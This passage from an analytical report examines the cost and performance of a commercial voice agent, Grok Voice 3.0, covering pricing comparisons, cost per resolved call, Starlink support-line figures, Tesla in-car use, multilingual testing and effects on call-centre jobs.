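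With per-minute billing, SpaceXSI covers the extra cost if a call needs a lot of reasoning or builds up a long history. The business still pays more for long calls, including any silence. With token billing, the business pays more when the agent talks a lot or the history grows, but silence is usually free because OpenAI's software filters it out. Token billing could therefore suit a company whose customers often leave the phone to check their equipment.

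When xAI launched its first voice model for developers in December 2025, it compared its flat price of 5 cents a minute with an estimated 10 cents for OpenAI. OpenAI has since started billing by time for GPT-Live-1. The voice model costs 5 cents a minute, including silence, and the business pays separately for the second model. GPT-Live-1 is cheaper than Grok Voice 3.0 if that second model and its tools cost less than 3 cents a minute.

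### Does it cost less than its competitors?

In its launch announcement, SpaceXSI claimed that Grok Voice 3.0 "costs less than other frontier models". The company based its comparison on Artificial Analysis' cost measure, which uses a fixed set of 40 spoken logic puzzles from Big Bench Audio. Artificial Analysis calculates the cost of completing the set and scales it to an hour of input audio (the spoken questions).

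These were Artificial Analysis' figures in mid-November:

| Model | Cost per hour of input audio | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 High | $10.75 | 75.2 |
| GPT-Live-1 (with GPT-6 Astra) | $5.83 | 83.2 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | $4.80 | 86.9 |
| GPT-Live-1 (with Sol) | $4.47 | 80.1 |
| Phonic 1 (High) | $4.20 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | $3.50 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | $0.84 | 74.5 |

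Grok Voice 3.0 costs less than OpenAI's strongest models. It is 18% cheaper than GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra and 55% cheaper than GPT-Realtime-2.1 High, but slightly more expensive than GPT-Live-1 with Sol.

The claim is false for Google's models. Grok costs 37% more than Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking and almost six times as much as the standard version. SpaceXSI evidently considered the Extended Thinking version a competitor, because it included that version in its table of test scores. But the cost comparison that 杨 relays from the announcement includes only the two OpenAI models. Phonic 1 also costs less than Grok, but it took first place on the index two weeks after SpaceXSI made the claim.

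The launch coverage also quoted costs per task, which Riley gives as about 2.5 cents for Grok Voice 3.0, 3 cents for GPT-Live-1 and 5.5 cents for GPT-Realtime-2.1. These are almost certainly the hourly costs applied to one average question. At $4.80 an hour, 2.5 cents pays for 18.8 seconds, and the OpenAI figures work out to 18.5 and 18.4 seconds. The per-task figures therefore add no new evidence, and the "task" is a logic puzzle, not a support call. On the same basis, Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking would cost 1.8 cents per puzzle and the standard version 0.4 cents.

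The measure probably understates Grok's cost, because its $4.80 is exactly the list price for an hour. SpaceXSI also charges for the agent's speaking time, so an hour of questions should cost more with the answers included. If a typical question lasted 18.5 seconds and Grok took 10 seconds to answer, the 28.5 seconds would cost 3.8 cents instead of 2.5. That is more than the 3 cents quoted for GPT-Live-1, although OpenAI's figure could also be too low if it leaves out the answers.

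The puzzles are also short, so the measure leaves out the cost of repeatedly processing a long conversation. They also lack tool calls and policy documents, which add tokens for GPT-Live-1's second model but don't change Grok's per-minute rate. The two models' costs could easily compare differently on a business's own calls.

### Building the agent from separate parts

A cascaded system using SpaceXSI's own transcription and text-to-speech products is a cheaper alternative. Streaming transcription costs $0.20 an hour, so six minutes would cost 2 cents. Text-to-speech costs $15 per million characters. If the agent spoke for three minutes at 150 words a minute, it would use roughly 2,700 characters, which would cost about 4 cents.

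The text model between them would cost more. Suppose SpaceXSI's Grok 4.7 processes 6,000 input tokens before each of 20 replies and generates 200 tokens per reply. At the listed prices, that costs about 8 cents if the input is cached and 26 cents if it isn't. The whole call would cost between 14 and 32 cents, compared with 48 cents for Grok Voice 3.0.

The saving comes with more engineering work, and it could disappear if the cascade resolved fewer calls.

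### The cost of a resolved call

A business pays for failed calls as well as successful ones. OpenAI advises developers to compare the cost per successful task, with failed attempts included. For a voice agent, that is

Cost per resolved call = price per minute × average minutes / share of calls resolved

SpaceXSI reports that Grok Voice resolves about 70% of Starlink's calls without a human. If every call takes six minutes and costs $0.48, whether or not the agent resolves it, each resolved call costs $0.48/0.70, or $0.69. This doesn't include the cost of the phone line or the staff who handle the remaining 30%.

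The result changes with both the length of the calls and the share resolved:

| Average call | 50% resolved | 70% resolved | 90% resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | $0.48 | $0.34 | $0.27 |
| 6 minutes | $0.96 | $0.69 | $0.53 |
| 10 minutes | $1.60 | $1.14 | $0.89 |

Shortening a call reduces its cost proportionally. At Grok's price, the extra 58 seconds that version 2.0 spent on the demonstration dental booking cost about 8 cents.

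### Compared with a person

Suppose an employee costs $20 an hour and takes six minutes per call, so each call costs $2.00. If Grok answers first, the average call costs $0.48 for the model and $0.60 for staff to handle the 30% of calls it doesn't resolve. The total is $1.08, which saves the business $0.92 per call.

The saving shrinks if the agent resolves the easy calls and leaves the hard ones to staff. If each hard call takes ten minutes, the average cost rises to $1.48. That is still less than $2.00, assuming calls would have averaged six minutes without the agent.

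The agent breaks even when a call handled by a person costs the same as a call the agent resolves, which is $0.69 in the six-minute example. That equals staff costs of $6.86 per hour of conversation ($4.80 divided by 0.70). A company that pays an outsourced call centre less than that would lose money on the agent. Phone charges, software development and checking the agent's work raise the break-even point.

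### When a cheap model is expensive

The model with the lowest cost per resolved call can still be the most expensive overall, because staff have to handle the calls it fails. The next table combines Artificial Analysis' hourly costs, applied to a six-minute call, with each model's success rate on τ-Voice and an assumed cost of $2.00 for a person to handle each failed call.

| Model | Model cost per call | Cost per resolved call | Total per call, with staff |
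|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1 (High) | $0.42 | $0.53 | $0.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | $0.35 | $0.51 | $0.98 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | $0.48 | $0.67 | $1.05 |
| GPT-Live-1 (with GPT-6 Astra) | $0.58 | $0.78 | $1.09 |
| GPT-Live-1 (with Sol) | $0.45 | $0.75 | $1.26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | $0.08 | $0.28 | $1.48 |

Standard Gemini 3.8 Live has by far the lowest cost per resolved call but the highest total cost, because it fails about 70% of these calls. Grok is cheaper overall if a call handled by a person costs more than about 95 cents. The totals for Grok, Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking and GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra are too close to rank, since an error of five percentage points in a success rate changes the total by 10 cents.

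On the same assumptions, Grok Voice 1.0 would have cost $1.26 per call and version 2.0 $1.35, both more than version 3.0. The summer upgrade to version 2.0 would have made difficult calls more expensive overall, because the model's success rate rose too little to offset the higher price.

For a simple booking that takes three minutes, Grok Voice 3.0 would cost 29 cents in total and Google's standard Gemini 3.8 Live 11 cents, assuming staff at the same hourly cost and the success rates from the Speech Agent Arena.

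These totals apply only if the business notices each failure and passes the call to a person. Unnoticed mistakes can cost more than the model. If one call in 50 ended with a mistaken $30 credit, the credits would average 60 cents per call, compared with 48 cents for six minutes of Grok Voice.

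## Customer calls at Starlink and conversations in Tesla cars

Starlink uses Grok Voice to answer about 20,000 phone calls a day. SpaceXSI reports that roughly 70% of its support calls end without human help and that one in four sales calls ends in a purchase. These figures, which probably describe versions older than 3.0, show that the model can handle a busy phone line, but not how many callers had their problem solved. Tesla drivers talk to Grok far more often, mostly about errands where a mistake is easier to correct.

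### What the Starlink agent can do

Starlink began answering calls with Grok in April 2026. The agent introduces itself as an AI assistant and holds a full conversation instead of offering a keypad menu, according to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX rolls out Grok AI voice assistant for Starlink customer support* (2026). xAI's *How Starlink handles 20,000 calls a day on Grok Voice* (2026) describes many callers as older people in rural areas who prefer the phone. Calls cover hundreds of combinations of service plans and hardware.

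If a dish has failed, the agent runs diagnostics, looks up the replacement options, confirms the address on file and ships the new equipment. The same agent verifies customers and issues credits, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨SpaceX推出語音模型Grok Voice 3.0*, a Hong Kong news report on the October launch. It also takes orders from new customers. Each job can go wrong in its own way:

| Job | Possible mistake | Likely cost |
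|---|---|---|
| Verify a customer | Accepts the wrong person | A stranger can change the account or have equipment sent out |
| Diagnose hardware | Blames the dish when a cable is loose | An unnecessary replacement, and days offline for the customer |
| Issue a credit | Credits the wrong account or amount | Lost money that nobody may notice |
| Send a replacement | Ships to an old address | A lost dish and a second shipment |
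| Take an order | Sells a home plan to someone who wants to travel with the dish | A cancellation or a return |

Starlink's earlier hotline required a phone number linked to an account before a customer could get help. The Grok line dropped that requirement, so new customers, who have no account yet, can get help too. This makes verification more important, because the agent now has to establish who is calling before it changes anything.

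Most of these mistakes wouldn't worsen the reported figures. For example, an agent that gave a credit to everyone who complained would have excellent figures, because it would end many calls quickly and without human help.

SpaceXSI was more cautious when it automated its own written support with Grok Bot, its AI agent for longer tasks. At first, Grok Bot could write only internal notes, and a person had to approve every change it proposed, as SpaceXSI (2026) explained in September. Phone callers can't wait long for an approval, but a business could take a similar precaution by giving the model recorded calls and comparing the actions it proposes with what the staff did.

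### The figures from April to October

The company has published three main sets of figures for the Starlink line. The August article is inconsistent, with lower figures in the display at the top than in the text.

| | April | August, display | August, text | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a day | Not given | 15,000 on weekdays | About 20,000 on weekdays and 10,000 at weekends | About 20,000 |
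| Support calls handled without a human | 70% | 60% | Around 70% | Roughly 70% |
| Sales calls ending in a purchase | 20% | Not given | 24.5% in English, mid-20s overall | One in four |

The call volume may not have grown between August and October, because the August text already gives about 20,000 calls a day. That figure is for weekdays. With 10,000 calls on each weekend day, the line would take 120,000 calls a week, or an average of about 17,000 a day.

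The share of support calls handled without a human was the same in October as in April, although version 2.0 had replaced version 1.0 as the current model between those months. If the 60% in the August display is right, the share fell for a time. The sales rate rose from 20% to about 25%. A better model may have caused the rise, but so may a promotion, a price cut or a change in who was calling.

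The October figures are weak evidence about Grok Voice 3.0. SpaceXSI published them on the day it released the model, and all three match the August text. Starlink could have tried version 3.0 before the release, but SpaceXSI probably repeated its August figures.

On 24 August the company wrote on X that Starlink used Grok Voice to "resolve" over 15,000 calls a day, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Voice is handling 15,000 Starlink calls a day at production scale* (2026). That would be 75% of calls if the line took 20,000 a day, which is higher than either August figure, and all of them if it took 15,000. The company probably used "resolve" loosely to mean "answer".

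People still handle 4,500 calls a day if they take over 30% of 15,000, and 8,000 if they take over 40% of 20,000. Even so, 24/7 Wall St. called the post the first proof that the model can replace a human call centre.

Most of the calls seem to be about support. The August display shows 3,000 orders a week. At a 24.5% sales rate, that would take about 12,000 sales calls, or a tenth of the weekly total. The actual number of sales calls may be lower, because the post on X counts orders placed by chat as well as by phone.

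### Why containment is not the same as a solved problem

In April, xAI called its 70% figure a "resolution rate". In August it called a similar figure "voice containment", which usually means the share of support calls that end without a transfer to a human. The two rates would be equal only if every caller who wasn't transferred had their problem solved.

Some callers give up. Others follow the agent's advice, find that the dish still doesn't work and call back the next day, so one unsolved problem can count as two contained calls.

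Starlink callers can also reach a person without a transfer by asking the agent to schedule a call from an employee. The company hasn't explained whether it counts a call that ends this way as contained. Callers could instead hang up and dial another number. In May, *How to Contact Starlink Customer Service* (Rivera, 2026) still listed separate support hotlines for customers in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

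Suppose that 1,000 people call for support and the agent transfers 300 of them. The containment rate is 70%. But if 60 of the remaining callers hung up in frustration, 50 only arranged a callback, and 90 had to call again about the same fault, the agent solved the problem in only 500 calls, or 50%. These numbers are invented, but a gap of this size between containment and resolution would raise the cost of a resolved six-minute call from $0.69 to $0.96.

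The rate also depends on who calls. Starlink's app and website have a Grok chatbot for written questions. A rate of 70% is more impressive if the chatbot handles the easy questions and leaves harder ones for the phone line, and less impressive if many people call just to ask when a parcel will arrive.

Starlink's 70% containment rate doesn't confirm Grok Voice 3.0's 71.6% on τ-Voice's simulated calls. τ-Voice requires the right changes to the customer's records, while containment requires only that no human took over. Between versions 1.0 and 3.0, the τ-Voice score Artificial Analysis measured also rose by 19.5 points, while Starlink's reported rate stayed at about 70%.

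### The A/B test of version 2.0

In July, xAI reported that version 2.0 had brought a "significant increase" in both sales and containment in an A/B test at Starlink. An A/B test is a better comparison than the one between April and October because it splits calls between two versions, ideally at random, so that promotions and outages affect both equally.

It didn't publish the size of either increase. In statistics, "significant" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, and with this many calls, even a tiny difference can be significant. If Starlink split 20,000 calls evenly and about 70% of each half were contained, the margin of error on the difference would be 1.3 points. After a week of 120,000 calls, it would be about half a point. A "significant" gain could therefore be anything from trivial to large. But the published containment rate was about 70% both before and after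 the switch, which is hard to reconcile with a large, lasting gain.

xAI did describe changes in how version 2.0 talks. The company trained it towards patterns from real human conversations, so it uses shorter sentences and asks one question at a time. This should help a caller who is standing on a ladder with a phone in one hand.

The test compared two versions of Grok. It can't show how Grok compares with GPT-Live-1, or with a trained employee.

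### What would make the figures informative

Starlink probably has most of the data it would need to settle these questions:

- The share of contained callers who contact support again within a week about the same problem. This would catch failed repairs and callers who gave up but tried again.
- Satisfaction ratings from a random sample of callers, including those who hung up. A survey at the end of the call would miss the angriest ones.
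- An audit of credits and replacements. For example, if technicians test the returned dishes and find that many work, the agent is replacing equipment too readily.
- The same measures for employees who take randomly chosen calls. If they solve 60% of problems at the first attempt, an agent that solves 55% would be a bargain, but if they solve 90%, it would be a poor substitute.

Starlink has so far praised Grok without giving measurements. In the August article, its customer experience director, Jeff Honeywell, said that Grok made support feel effortless.

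xAI also built version 1.0 in close collaboration with Starlink. The model may therefore suit Starlink's calls better than those of a bank or an airline, and another business shouldn't assume that it will reach 70% in its first month.

### Accounts from outside the company

Journalists' accounts of the line are few and brief. Tech Newsday reported that in testing, an employee called back within minutes of a service complaint. This is encouraging, because an agent that can't help should at least make it easy to reach someone who can. But a quick callback in the first weeks doesn't show how long people wait after a storm knocks out thousands of dishes. Rivera wrote that the AI "isn't perfect" but gets a customer's problem heard sooner.

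For many customers, the alternative was a written support ticket. Rivera expected a reply in a few days and mentioned customers who had reported waiting up to three weeks. Starlink introduced 24-hour live phone support only in February, two months before the Grok line. Tesla North's *Starlink Finally Launches 24/7 Live Phone Support* (2026), which reported the launch, called customer service arguably Starlink's most persistent weak point.

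Complaints to the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, are consistent with this. The magazine Fast Company obtained nearly 1,000 of them, covering five years. Telecompetitor, a telecoms news site, reported that about 36% contain the word "support" and 28% the word "ticket". Many of these customers alleged that they received only automated replies and couldn't reach a person by phone.

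People who complain to a regulator aren't typical customers, and most of the complaints probably predate the Grok line. Still, the complaints suggest that an agent that answers at once and solves even half the problems could be a real improvement for Starlink's customers. A company that already answers its phones well would have less to gain. Some of the complaints are about automated replies, and a caller who can't get past the agent may feel just as stuck as one with an unanswered ticket.

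There is little evidence from businesses outside Musk's companies. SpaceXSI's customer stories also feature Vapi, which sells tools for building voice agents, for its "flagship voices"; the delivery company Gopuff, for a shopping agent; and LiveKit, a SpaceXSI partner, for agents that developers build. A buyer would learn more from containment and repeat-call rates on an unrelated company's support line than from another Starlink figure.

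### What Tesla drivers use it for

Grok quickly gained new functions in Tesla cars in 2026. In the spring, Tesla still told owners that Grok was in beta and that it did not issue commands to the vehicle. By August it could plan trips, make phone calls, play music and adjust the climate controls, according to xAI's *How Tesla enables drivers to control the car with Grok Voice* (2026). For example, a driver can ask for a route home that stops at the grocery store and then at swimming practice to drop off the children. Grok finds the addresses and adds both stops without the driver touching the screen.

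Drivers also check their calendars and answer email through Connectors, which link Grok to other services. For longer tasks, such as ordering coffee or booking dinner, they use Grok Bot, whose voice mode has run on Grok Voice 3.0 since October.

These conversations differ from support calls in several ways:

| | Starlink call | Tesla conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | A caller whose identity the agent has to check | Usually the driver, but passengers talk too |
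| Sound | Often a poor phone line | A moving car, with road noise and music |
| A typical mistake | A credit to the wrong account | A stop at the wrong grocery store |
| Who can notice it | Often nobody during the call | The driver, who can see the route |
| If the agent can't help | An employee takes over or rings back | The driver does it by hand, perhaps after parking |

Sending email and making bookings carry more risk than playing music or adjusting seat heaters. A driver can't safely proofread a message on a screen, so the agent should read it back before sending it. Passengers complicate timing because the agent has to ignore remarks they make to each other. Artificial Analysis' timing test doesn't check whether it does.

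SpaceXSI counts millions of conversations a day across Tesla and SpaceX. Nearly all must take place outside the Starlink line, because 20,000 calls would be only 1% of two million conversations. The total shows that the service can handle heavy traffic and that drivers use it. It doesn't show how often Grok did what drivers asked, since a driver who repeats a failed request three times may add to the count. Containment can't measure this in the cars, because no employee can take over.

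### Calls in other languages

SpaceXSI promotes Grok Voice for support in more than 25 languages, and the Starlink agent takes calls in several. But the number of languages doesn't show how well the model works in each. τ-Voice 2.0 tests only English, and the systems in ServiceNow's multilingual test lost an average of 17 points outside English.

The most relevant test of Grok is Sierra's *τ-Multilingual* (2026), which adapts 150 customer service tasks, 50 for each of three kinds of business, to six languages. As in τ-Voice, an AI system plays the caller. The test covered Grok Voice 1.0 and two settings each of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, with 4,500 main calls in total.

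Grok Voice 1.0 took 150 of those calls in each language, so its score in any one language has a margin of error of up to 8 points. It is also two releases old, and version 3.0's English scores can't show how well the new model would do in other languages.

Names are one likely difficulty. A caller may say and spell a name in Mandarin while the company's database stores it in Latin letters, so the agent has to match the two to find the account. Sierra's researchers tested this on 30 retail tasks in Hindi and Mandarin. One variant gave the customers English names, and another stored the local names in their own script. The researchers ran these variants on the OpenAI and Google models but not on Grok. A business that plans to take calls in these languages should test the agent with its own customer records.

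Starlink's results could differ widely between languages without the overall figures showing it. If 80% of support calls were in English and the agent contained 75% of them, it could contain 50% of calls in other languages and still average 70%. xAI acknowledges that the sales rate varies by locale, but gives a separate figure only for English.

### The effect on call centre jobs

Without Grok, people would have to answer these calls, or nobody would. If Grok handles 14,000 calls on a weekday without transferring them to a person, and each takes six minutes, the calls total 1,400 hours. That is a day's work for about 230 employees who each talk to customers for six hours.

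The effect may mostly be on hiring. Starlink had offered little phone support before and was gaining customers, so 230 people didn't necessarily lose their jobs. SpaceXSI reported that its written support tickets had risen by 175% with no new staff, and that it might have hired 200 more people without Grok Bot.

The figure of 200 is only the company's estimate and is for Grok Bot, not Grok Voice. But Tech Newsday described the phone line in similar terms, as SpaceX's alternative to expanding its human support teams.
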